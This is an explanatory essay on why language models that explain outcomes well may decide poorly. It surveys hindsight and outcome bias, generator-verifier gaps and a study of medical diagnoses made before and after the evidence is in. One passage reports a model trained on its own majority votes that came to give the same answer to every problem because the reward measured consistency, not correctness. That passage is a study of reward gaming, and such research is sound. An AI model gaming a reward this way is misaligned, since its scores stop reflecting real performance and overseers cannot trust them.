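# Why AI models that explain outcomes well may still decide badly

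## Explaining an outcome and making a choice are different tasks

A large language model is an AI system that learns to write from huge amounts of text. People use these models to explain things that have already happened, such as why a server crashed, why a patient got worse, or why a bid failed. They also use them to choose, or to advise someone who is choosing, before anyone knows how things will turn out. Both tasks produce fluent reasoning about causes and options, so the results look much alike. But the outcome is available only when the model is explaining, so a good record at explaining is not automatically evidence of skill at choosing. Psychologists studied the same difference in people decades before language models existed, and a malpractice case from the United States illustrates it.

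In July 1999 Daniel Merenstein, then a trainee family doctor, saw a 53-year-old man for a check-up. He explained the risks and benefits of the PSA test, a blood test that screens for prostate cancer, and noted the conversation in the man's chart. According to Krist, in *How Physicians Approach Prostate Cancer*, the patient declined the test. Another doctor later ordered it without discussion, and the man turned out to have an incurable cancer and sued. Nearly all the national guidelines recommended the conversation Merenstein had held, because screening had uncertain benefits and could lead to harm. Merenstein (2004), in *Winners and Losers*, recalls that the patient's lawyer argued the doctor should have skipped the discussion and ordered the test. Four physicians testified that they did so with men over 50. In June 2003 the jury cleared Merenstein and found his training programme liable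 for $1 million.

The jurors may have given more weight to common practice than to the cancer. But if the later test had come back normal, a lawsuit would have been very unlikely, even though the July 1999 conversation would have been the same. By Merenstein's account, the research did not show that earlier detection would have changed the outcome. Yet in the year before the trial, he stopped discussing the risks of screening with his patients and ordered more tests.

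### What the chooser could know

The lawyer gave the jury a post-hoc analysis, which explains, after a choice or event, what happened, why, and what should have been done. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the chooser could know at the time, regardless of its result. People confuse the two in everyday life. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a company that judges its hiring decisions by how well the new employee performs rather than by how thoughtfully it chose.

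Regret measures the quality of a decision. It is the expected value of the best available option minus the expected value of the option chosen, where "expected value" means the average result over many repetitions. A choice with zero regret had the highest expected value of the available options, even if it turned out badly.

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that acts by running other programs, must convert a file. Tool A succeeds 90% of the time and tool B 60%, at equal cost. Choosing A has a regret of zero, while choosing B has a regret of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 successes per run. A judge who looks only at results will reject 10% of the choices of A and approve 60% of the choices of B. If the agent picks each tool 50 times, the judge can expect to reject 5 choices of A and approve 30 choices of B, misgrading 35 of the 100 choices.

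How much a judge can learn from a result depends on what the judge already knows. A judge who cannot see which tool the agent picked, and who starts at even odds, should raise the probability that it was B from 50% to 80% after a single failure. A judge who sees the pick and knows both success rates learns nothing more from the failure. If nobody knows the success rates, the obvious way to learn them is from a long series of results.

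Now suppose the agent picks A, A fails, and a model writes in the post-mortem that the file was too large for A and the agent should have used B. The model may be right about why A failed, but its advice follows only if the agent could have seen the file's size, and known that size mattered, before it chose. In that case, 90% was the wrong figure for this file and the choice may have been a poor one. Otherwise, the model is recommending a worse tool because of one unlucky run.

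Real decisions seldom come with agreed success rates. In the 2015 Super Bowl the Seattle Seahawks, one yard from a winning touchdown, threw a pass that an opponent intercepted, and they lost. Many called it the worst play call in the game's history, while the coach, Pete Carroll, called it "the worst result of a call ever", as The Conversation reports. Princeton CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling* made a rough estimate of the odds. Passing first and then running twice won 97.90% of the time, running twice won 97.75%, and the best sequence, run, pass, run, won 98.06%. On those numbers the regret of the call was 0.16 percentage points. One reader of the post objected that the quarterback's interception rate in post-season games was 7%, where the post had assumed 1%. If the same calculation uses 7%, with fewer incomplete passes to make room for it, passing first wins only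 about 92% of the time, which makes it a real mistake. This dispute is about the quality of the decision, because both sides are arguing about the odds before the play.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Once people know how an event ended, they find it hard to judge how likely that ending was beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the event had ended. Each of these four was given a different ending, so three of them learned something false. Everyone then assigned a probability to each ending, with the four adding up to 100%.

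Among English-speaking students, those who knew no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six sub-experiments and four events. In all 24, students who had read an ending rated it more probable than those who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also affected how relevant students found the evidence. Hebrew-speaking students read the same passage, which included the detail that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who thought the British had won rated that detail's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11.

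A rise like that can be reasonable, as Fischhoff concedes, because someone who hears that the Gurkas won may have learned something about colonial wars. His second experiment is better evidence of error, because he gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. In 13 of 16 comparisons they still rated the stated ending as more likely than uninformed students had, by 9.2 points on average. A third group had to guess the answers of students who did not know the ending and did little better, with a rise of 8.7 points.

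Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference, with an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. The evidence for hindsight bias in general goes far beyond this one procedure. Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers, on subjects from medical diagnosis to auditing. But it remains unclear how large the effect is with short stories about remote events. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible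 effect.

Roese and Vohs also explain when knowing the outcome helps. A doctor who has today's X-ray should use it to plan today's treatment. The mistake is using it to judge a colleague who had only last year's. They also report that the better the story someone can tell about an outcome, the greater the hindsight bias, which matters for any system that writes well.

Hindsight bias distorts the odds that people assign to what happened. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told their subjects the odds to test whether results would still affect their judgment. Twenty undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of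 patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over all matched pairs of cases, the difference was 0.70 points. Eight of the students then had to say whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had also shown the bias in their ratings.

Medical stories leave room for a suspicion that the doctor knew something more. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even results that never happened had an effect. If he took the safe $200, they rated the decision 15.1 when the gamble would have failed and 9.3 when it would have paid. (Economists' "regret theory" concerns comparisons of this sort, between what one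 got and what one might have got. That regret depends on how things turned out, while regret as defined above does not.)

The last of their five experiments gives the most reason to doubt track records. Students in Baron's course on decision making imagined a partner who bet for both of them on drawing a red card, twice. In one version, the partner drew first from a "mystery" deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. If the first card was red, switching was a mistake, because the red card was evidence that the mystery deck held many more red cards. If it was black, switching was right. So partners who lost twice had decided better than partners who won twice. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less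 willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. This effect was larger than in the original, though the change of design makes the sizes hard to compare. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated successes higher. Most of this sample did not accept the principle that most of Baron and Hershey's students had accepted but failed to apply. Some researchers would not call every such judgment a bias. Hershey and Baron themselves criticised other studies for failing to show that the judgments were biased, and Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that how people judge by results is worth studying whether or not they are wrong to do so.

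In tests of language models, hindsight bias is a reason to hide the outcome from the model while it decides. Researchers have since measured hindsight effects directly in models. Outcome bias is a reason to hide the outcome from whoever grades the decision, or to grade by regret, which does not use the outcome.

### Level gap and dissociation

Suppose a model scores 85% when it explains finished cases and 60% when it decides open ones. This is a level gap, meaning that its average score is higher on analysis than on decisions. Even a real gap may mean little more than that the first test was easier. A dissociation is a stronger claim. It means that skill at analysis does not predict skill at decisions, across models or across cases. Four invented models show the difference.

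| Model | Analysis score | Decision score: level gap only | Decision score: level gap and dissociation |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| X | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Y | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 75 | 55 | 55 |

The average gap is 20 points in both decision columns, which hold the same four scores in a different order. In the first, the better explainer is always the better decider, with a correlation of 1. Someone who can only test explanations would pick Z and get the best decisions available. In the second the correlation is exactly zero. The same buyer would still pick Z and would miss X, which explains worse and decides better. (Four models could never settle the matter in practice. With so few, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 before it passes the usual test of statistical significance, so a weak one proves nothing either way.)

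Within a single model, too, a correct explanation may not make a correct decision more likely. Suppose a model explains 80 of 100 cases correctly and decides 60 correctly. If it decides correctly in 48 of the 80 cases it explained correctly and in 12 of the other 20, it is right 60% of the time whether or not its explanation was correct.

To show a dissociation between explaining and deciding, a study needs to test the same model on both tasks, using the same cases, prompt, tools and time to reason. If one model explains engineering failures well and another picks stocks badly, that isn't evidence of a dissociation. The study should grade an analysis on whether it identifies the true causes and gives advice the chooser could have followed at the time, and grade a decision by its regret. Grading decisions by their results adds luck to the scores, which hides real connections between the skills.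 If half the variation in each set of scores is noise, two perfectly correlated skills will show a correlation of only 0.5.

The correlation between analysis and decision scores can mislead in either direction. If the analysis task is so easy that every model scores between 95% and 97%, the scores vary too little to show a correlation, and the two skills can look separate even if they are not. The scores can also rise and fall together even if the skills are separate, because some cases are harder in every respect and some models are more capable overall. One way around this is to find something that should affect one score but not the other, which is how Roese and Vohs describe tests of dissociation between types of hindsight bias. Here the outcome is an obvious candidate, because a model can use it to improve an analysis but not a decision it has already made.

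### Predicting a decision, giving a reason for it and explaining it

So far "explanation" has meant an account of events, but it can also mean an account of why someone made a choice. A fluent account of this kind can get more credit than it deserves. The position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three claims about language models used to study human choices. Decision prediction is the claim that the model predicts what people choose, and accuracy on new choices supports it. Rationale generation is the claim that the model writes plausible reasons for a choice, and ratings from readers or experts support it. Decision explanation is the claim that the model's account reflects what actually produced or shaped the choice. Wang argues that the usual evidence supports prediction and rationale generation, but that researchers too often report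 it as evidence of explanation.

A model might predict which gambles people accept and attribute their choices to avoiding losses. A much less interesting system could do as well, with one component predicting the choice and a second using that prediction to add some textbook psychology. To rule that out, Wang proposes that researchers specify exactly what the account is supposed to track, in this case sensitivity to losses, and test it where rival accounts predict different choices. They might reframe the same gamble as a gain instead of a loss and see whether people's choices shift as the account implies. A successful test would support the account only for the tasks and populations tested. Wang also addresses objections to this approach. Some scientists regard accurate prediction as the main goal. Others point out that people's own reports of their reasons are often unreliable too, and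 Wang replies that this is why psychologists do not take such reports at face value.

Wang's subject is human decisions, so only part of the argument applies to a model's account of its own choices. The warning about reasons written after the fact applies fully, because a model can always produce a respectable motive after it has chosen. Testing the account is easier in one respect, since it only has to be faithful to the model's own computation, while Wang also has to check whether an account is true of the human being. Researchers can also rerun the model with one input changed, which they cannot do with a person who has already decided. Wang's three claims don't address whether the decision was any good. An agent might pick tool B and accurately report that it did so because B came first in the list, even though that choice leads to 0.3 fewer successes per run.

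## Theory: when checking an answer is easier than producing one

There is a well-known reason to expect models to be better at analysis than at decisions. For many problems, checking a proposed answer takes less work than finding one. People who could never solve a hard sudoku can still confirm that a finished grid repeats no digit in any row, column or box. If explaining an outcome is like checking an answer, and making a choice is like producing one, models should be better at explaining. Researchers have tested in detail whether checking is easier than producing, and found that it is for some tasks but not for others. The case for treating explaining as a kind of checking, and choosing as a kind of producing, is much weaker.

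### Picking the best of several answers

In this literature a generator is a model that produces answers, and a verifier is whatever judges them, often the same model with a different prompt. The generator-verifier gap (many papers write "generation-verification gap") means that a model recognises correct answers more reliably than it produces them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define it with two accuracies. One is the chance that a single answer from the model is correct. The other is the chance that a verifier's pick is correct, when the model has produced n answers to the same question and the verifier must choose one of them:

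single-answer accuracy = P(y = y\*)

best-of-n accuracy = P(f(x, y₁, …, yₙ) = y\*)

Here x is the question, y is an answer from the model, y\* is the correct answer and f is the verifier's choice. The gap is positive when best-of-n accuracy is higher.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on every attempt at every question. Five attempts all fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so at least one is correct about 83% of the time. A perfect verifier always identifies a correct answer when there is one, so it scores about 83%. An imperfect verifier might accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would accept 24 of the 30 correct ones and 21 of the 70 wrong ones, so only 53% of the answers it accepts (24 of 45) would be correct.

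The table shows how often the verifier picks a correct answer if it chooses at random from the answers it accepts, or from all the answers when it accepts none.

| Verifier | 5 samples | 10 samples | Very many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of correct and 30% of wrong answers | 51% | 53% | 53% |
| Accepts 80% of correct and 5% of wrong answers | 71% | 84% | 87% |
| Perfect | 83% | 97% | 100% |

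With the weakest verifier, extra samples soon stop helping. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.8/0.3, from 3:7 to 8:7, however many answers the model produces. This limits accuracy to about 53%. Reducing the share of wrong answers it accepts from 30% to 5% would raise the limit to 87%. Accepting every correct answer, but still 30% of the wrong ones, would raise it only to 59%.

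All these figures assume that attempts at the same question succeed or fail independently. If the model instead always solves 30% of the questions and never solves the rest, five samples contain a correct answer only 30% of the time, and no verifier choosing among them can raise accuracy above 30%.

### Early measurements

In an influential early comparison, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to summarise texts and to do four artificial tasks with exact answers, such as adding six-digit numbers. They measured three skills on the same scale. Generation was the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model estimated how likely each of two answers was to contain a flaw, and the researchers scored the answer it rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticised each answer, a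 person (or, for the artificial tasks, a program) judged whether the criticism was valid, and the researchers scored the answer these judgments favoured.

Discrimination and critique both beat generation wherever the model could do the task at all. Discrimination beat critique on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but the order was reversed on addition and a reading exam. For summaries, the difference didn't shrink in larger models, which suggests that a model can detect a poor answer without being able to write down what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues also offer another explanation, that the model may have recognised the style of careless writers. Critique is the closest of the three skills to post-hoc analysis, and even on the same answers, a model's skill at critique did not simply track its ability to tell good from bad.

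Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the gap a more general definition. Their verifier assigns each answer a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The gap is the average value of the answers after weighting, minus their average value before:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

where f is the generator, g the verifier and J the average value. In the example above, the gap for accepted answers is 53.3 − 30 = 23.3 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement, here 23.3/70, or 33%. They needed it because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain one point at most.

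For a single question, this definition gives the covariance between an answer's weight and its value, divided by the average weight. In the example, that is 0.105/0.45, or 23.3 points again. So a verifier helps if its scores tend to be higher for better answers. The formula also applies when answers aren't simply right or wrong, which matters for decisions.

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers per question and then score them itself. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from their own scores, while the relative gap grew with the amount of computing used to train the model. Only the largest models benefited on Sudoku, even though its answers are easier to check than to produce. One with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 8.8% of small 4-by-4 puzzles, and filtering its answers added 17 percentage points. A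 version with 7 billion parameters gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for every model. When models trained on their own filtered answers, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds.

These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the specific numbers are out of date. The sudoku result is still useful because sudoku's rules make solutions easy to check in principle, yet most of the models could not take advantage of that.

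### Facts, computations and taste

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes several generator-verifier gaps. A factual gap resembles the difference between recognising a name and recalling it. A model may accept that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names Paris when asked. A computational gap arises because some problems, such as sudoku, take much more work to solve than to check. An aesthetic gap is like the difference between admiring Shakespeare and being able to write like him. Models likewise sometimes prefer a stronger model's text to their own without being able to match it. The factual and computational gaps can be measured objectively, but this is very hard for the aesthetic gap.

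Davidson and colleagues score a verifier of facts as follows, where α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

U = (1 − α) × P(accept a correct answer) + α × P(reject a wrong answer)

They then subtract the larger of α and 1 − α, which is the score a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. When 70% of the answers are wrong, the weakest verifier in the table scores 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.73, while rejecting every answer would score 0.70. The verifier is therefore almost worthless for judging single answers, but using it as a filter raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 53%.

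To see where the factual gap comes from, the researchers taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. One fact was that "Hoibalbali" cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease. The training data contained only these facts, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to supply the answer and, separately, to say whether a proposed answer was correct.

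Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. The gap usually closed with enough training, though one small model kept it throughout. When the researchers then continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Finally, the researchers rewrote every sentence about a fact to give a new answer. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them. The training included no statement that the old answer was no longer true, and real-world updates seldom include one either.

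Testing models on invented facts in short, clean sentences is artificial, but similar patterns appear in much larger commercial models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model checks each answer separately, it accepts only the correct score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between producing scores and checking them. The models also had some trouble with facts that keep changing. They were less likely to reject a false claim about a song's chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

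This seems to contradict the trivia result from 2024. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned the facts in the earlier questions well enough for the gap to close. That explanation doesn't fully fit, because the largest model answered only 41% of the questions correctly. The difference in method may matter more. Song and colleagues had models sort their own answers, including errors they were likely to accept as correct, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied a correct answer and a plausible false one. Asking a model to criticise its own decision also makes it judge its own answer, as Song and colleagues did.

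### When models produce better than they judge

Some studies find the opposite order, with checking harder than producing. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. In one version of each task, the model or person wrote a response, and in the other they picked the correct response from a list. The hypothesis was that a person who writes as well as a model will be better than the model at picking. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing and lost to them at picking. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a text every time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate.

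The paradox compares models with people, so it doesn't require a model to judge worse than it produces. With images, the systems picked more accurately than they generated but still fell short of people. More direct evidence of dissociation comes from comparing tasks. People tended to pick more accurately on the tasks where people's written responses scored higher, and this link was weaker for GPT-4. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers a handful of tasks and different people did the writing and the picking.

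*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim et al., 2024) compared how accurately each model answered 905 trivia questions with how accurately it graded other models' answers. GPT-4 scored 88% at answering but only 80% at grading. GPT-3.5 scored 79% and 62%, while PaLM-2 graded slightly better than it answered. Much of GPT-4's shortfall came from grading a single weak model, whose replies often went on to new questions. GPT-4 graded the other two models' answers with 87% and 88% accuracy, about as well as it answered.

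The same study contains better evidence. On questions that GPT-4 had itself answered correctly, it still rejected 356 of 1,658 correct answers from other models and accepted 118 of 578 wrong ones, an error rate of about 20% in both directions. GPT-4 therefore did not reliably use whatever had enabled it to answer a question when it graded other models' answers to that question.

Both papers tested old models. More recent work finds a reversal in a harder kind of judging, where the model must write the check itself. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing a program. For each task, the model had to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases. Each model's score was the percentage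 of valid solutions its programs accepted minus the percentage of invalid ones they accepted, so perfect checking scores 100 and accepting or rejecting everything scores 0.

Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, with GPT-6-astra scoring highest. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to a task. Such checks are useless for best-of-n selection because they don't distinguish between candidates.

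In one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a check that listed the permitted operations but omitted a harmless query that the instructions allowed. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the check rejected them all. The model had tested its work with a solution that didn't use the query either, and even that test never passed. Other models' tests passed but were weak evidence that the checks worked, because the tests contained the same mistaken assumptions as the checks. A decision-maker who tests a plan only against the scenarios it was based on has the same problem.

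Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, used a deliberately simple task to isolate one reason why models that judge single answers well write such poor checks. They showed open models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". When asked about one word at a time, the models scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. When asked to list every word that fits, they scored between 0.26 and 0.48. But when three of them wrote the rule as a short program, they scored at least 0.98. They had understood the rule but were bad at producing the whole set of acceptable answers in one go.

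Letting a model reason first fixed this for GPT-5.1 and nearly fixed it for Claude Opus 4.8. It helped less with software tests, where the model has no simple rule to restate. There, reasoning reduced the gap between judging programs and writing tests for them from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude but did not help GPT-5.1. For the open models, discarding every test set that rejected a program already known to be correct cut wrongful rejections from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less. But only 5% to 39% of the test sets remained, and the method requires a known correct solution.

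### From answers to decisions

All of these experiments had an answer key, or a program or panel of people to stand in for one, which let the researchers grade the verifiers. In many of the tasks, the proposed answer also contained everything needed to check it, as a finished sudoku grid does. A proposed choice under uncertainty doesn't contain that information. The agent in the earlier example must convert a file with tool A, which works 90% of the time, or tool B, which works 60% of the time. To verify the proposal "use A", a critic has to estimate both success rates and compare them, which is the same work as choosing, so the theory gives no reason to expect the critic to be better than the chooser. Saunders and colleagues had already noticed this difficulty in assessing a proposal to solve climate change, which may require answers to hard economic questions that may in turn depend on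 predictions about the effects of climate change.

A gap is still possible for decisions, because Song and colleagues' definition allows an answer to be judged by its expected value instead of its correctness. A critic then improves the choice if the scores it gives before the action tend to be higher for options with higher expected value. A critic that has the two tools' records meets this condition, but one that gives higher scores to more fluent proposals may not.

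Sometimes an agent can check the results of its options before committing to one. If it can run both tools on copies of the file and inspect the results, it fails only when both tools fail. Assuming their failures are independent, that happens 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time, so the success rate rises from 90% to 96%. An agent that must make a single irreversible payment can't do this, but it can often check part of the decision, such as whether the payment is within the budget and goes to an account on the approved list. These checks rule out some bad options without showing which of the remaining ones is best.

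Explaining a known result is different from checking an answer. In the notation used earlier, a verifier has only x and y, while the writer of a post-mortem also has the outcome, which may supply most of what the analysis needs. A model could therefore write excellent post-mortems but vet proposals no better than chance.

Outcomes carry some information about the quality of a choice. Suppose the agent picks each tool 50 times, and a critic keeps only the choices that worked. It keeps 45 choices of A and 30 of B, so the share of A rises from 50% to 60%. In the terms used by Song and colleagues, this is a small positive gap. Someone could use the results to improve later choices, but understanding why tool B failed cannot change the choices already made for these 100 files.

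In mathematics, a model can often do without an outside check by answering the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the correct one can win with 30% of the votes. With only two options, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, and voting strengthens whatever preference the model already has. For example, if the agent chooses tool A in 30% of its attempts, a majority vote among five attempts will choose A only 16% of the time.

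Training on such votes can do worse damage. Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common of its own 32 answers to each mathematics problem. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained with the answer key. On one large set of problems, though, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the agreement among its answers rose sharply. By the end it was giving nearly the same final answer to every problem, which still earned a high reward because the reward measured consistency, not correctness.

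Practice at judging answers can make a model better at producing them when there is a reliable answer key. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small models on mathematics. One version practised solving problems, and the other practised only judging whether its own solutions were correct. On six tests, the trained judges solved an average of 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the trained solvers. Practice at solving improved judging less reliably. It changed the three models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points.

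This is the most encouraging result for the hope that good critics will become good deciders. But training used an answer key to mark each of the model's verdicts right or wrong. Training on decisions would require a similar label for the quality of each choice. Outcomes are a poor substitute, as the 35 misgraded choices in the two-tool example showed, so a critic trained on post-mortems might learn to recognise bad luck instead of bad choices.

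A model's skill at critique can therefore improve its choices when it has several different options and can check something relevant about them before it acts. For example, an agent repairing a server might draft five fixes and run each on a copy of the system. It gains little if it has only one idea, if the drafts and the tests all rest on the same mistaken belief about the fault, or if only the live system can show whether a fix works. A correct verdict also helps only if the agent acts on it. Models sometimes identify the better option but choose the other, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap, and sometimes find the flaw in a plan but fail to fix it.

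## Medical cases seen before and after the evidence is in

A doctor has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before knowing the answers, while someone who reads the finished case has them all. Researchers can test a model on the same case in both situations. In a foresight condition, the model must choose or predict before it has the relevant information. In a hindsight condition, it is given information that became available only after the point of choice. Ling (2026) compared the two in *From Hindsight to Foresight* and found that diagnoses were right about 40 percentage points more often in hindsight. It is harder to say how much of that difference comes from poor choices, because a model that is given the results has an advantage that no chooser could match.

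### The same cases in three conditions

Ling started with 320 written cases from three existing collections. In the first condition, the model read each case in full and then named a diagnosis. It was right on 190. Ling dropped six of these after quality checks and three more because they contained too few facts, which left 181 for the main comparison.

In the foresight condition, the model saw only the patient's opening complaint and then requested one piece of information at a time, such as a symptom or a blood test. A simple program compared the wording of each request with the facts recorded in the case and returned at most one of them. In the hindsight condition, the model saw all the recorded facts and ranked the six most useful for reaching a diagnosis, but did not see the correct diagnosis. After each request or selected fact, a fresh call to the model made a diagnosis from the opening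 complaint and the facts so far. (The appendix gives the model as DeepSeek V3.2, although the main text names GPT-5.5.)

The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses. In the last column, each case's hindsight list is cut to as many facts as the model had obtained in foresight.

| Requests or selected facts | Cases | Foresight | Hindsight | Hindsight, same number of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
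| 3 | 181 | 33.1% | 73.5% | 63.0% |
| 6 | 181 | 42.0% | 75.7% | 70.7% |
| 12 | 140 | 47.9% | 77.1% | 69.3% |

After three requests, the model was right only in hindsight on 78 cases and only in foresight on five. Part of this difference arose because three requests produced only 2.09 facts on average. When the number of facts was matched, hindsight still led by 29.8 points. Ling's main results also give 52.5% in foresight and 77.3% in hindsight for all 181 cases after twelve requests. But according to the appendix, the 181-case test ended at six requests, so the figures for the 140-case subset are safer to use.

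The gap also appeared in other models, though it was smaller. On a shared set of 59 cases, with three requests, the gap was 23.7 points for GLM 5.2, 20.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, 18.6 for GPT-5.5 and 8.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek's gap on these cases was half its gap on the full set, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which cases are used.

An earlier and looser test covered ten models. They were right 91.0% of the time with the whole case, 74.2% in foresight and 86.5% in hindsight, where the selector could also use the model's own diagnosis of the complete case. These results allow a rough check for dissociation. Across the ten models, foresight accuracy correlates only weakly with accuracy on whole cases (about 0.24) and with hindsight accuracy (about 0.37). But with ten models a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to pass the usual test of significance,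 and each model faced a somewhat different set of cases. Ling's study shows a large gap in accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether the models that do best with a finished case are also the best at asking questions.

### Where the requests went wrong

In the main test, the model made 1,086 requests over six rounds. Of these, 58.7% returned a new fact, 25.3% returned a fact the model already had, and 16.0% matched nothing in the case. The share that returned a new fact fell from 90.6% on the first request to 41.4% on the sixth. In 64.6% of cases, six requests did not turn up the fact that the model ranked first in hindsight.

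Ling concludes that models often fail to seek evidence they can later recognise as useful. But a case Ling uses as an illustration suggests that the matching program is partly responsible. A 22-year-old man had pain and swelling in his ring finger after it caught in another player's jersey. This had torn a tendon from the bone, and he could not bend the fingertip. In hindsight, the model ranked the catch in the jersey and the inability to bend the fingertip as the top evidence, and the diagnosis was right.

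In foresight, the model's third request was about the finger's appearance and range of motion. The program repeated a note about tenderness that it had already supplied. The sixth request was about fever and past injury, and the program found no match. When the model asked for a blood count and inflammatory markers, it got the man's blood pressure. Its final diagnosis was an infected joint. The model had asked about both decisive facts, and a real patient would probably have supplied them. So a model can ask for a fact and still not obtain it, and nobody has counted how many of the 64.6% are like this.

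To rule out problems with wording, Ling replaced the free-text requests with a fixed menu of 103 items. On 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% with either method, against 75.0% in hindsight. However, the menu items went through the same matching program and failed to match about as often, 122 times in 720 requests compared with 118 for free text. In one case of lupus, the model chose a skin examination three times and got nothing, then chose the history of the patient's skin and received the examination finding. The menu also led to many more repeated requests, 335 against 190 with free text. The lack of a gain is therefore weak evidence that the matching did not lower accuracy. In a test with 50 cases, all four models did better with the menu after three requests, by 2 to 12 points.

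Some of the loss came after the evidence arrived. In the main test, the model obtained a new fact 330 times while its diagnosis was wrong, and its next diagnosis was still wrong 272 times. When the new fact was the one the model had ranked first in hindsight, the diagnosis stayed wrong in 15 of 38 cases. The order of the facts also mattered. Ling averaged accuracy over the first six facts in 100 cases and got 70.3% when the hindsight facts came in their ranked order, but 44.3% when the same facts came in reverse, because the useful ones then arrived late.

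Ling also tested whether missing facts caused wrong diagnoses. In one experiment, adding the top-ranked missing fact after three requests corrected 16.7% of 114 wrong diagnoses, while adding another unseen fact from the same case corrected 5.3%. In a later experiment, also after three requests, the two kinds of addition corrected 47.4% and 10.5% of 95 wrong diagnoses. Both experiments drew on the same 121 wrong diagnoses, so the choice of cases cannot explain much of the difference between their results. The missing facts clearly matter, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

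### The advantage of having seen the results

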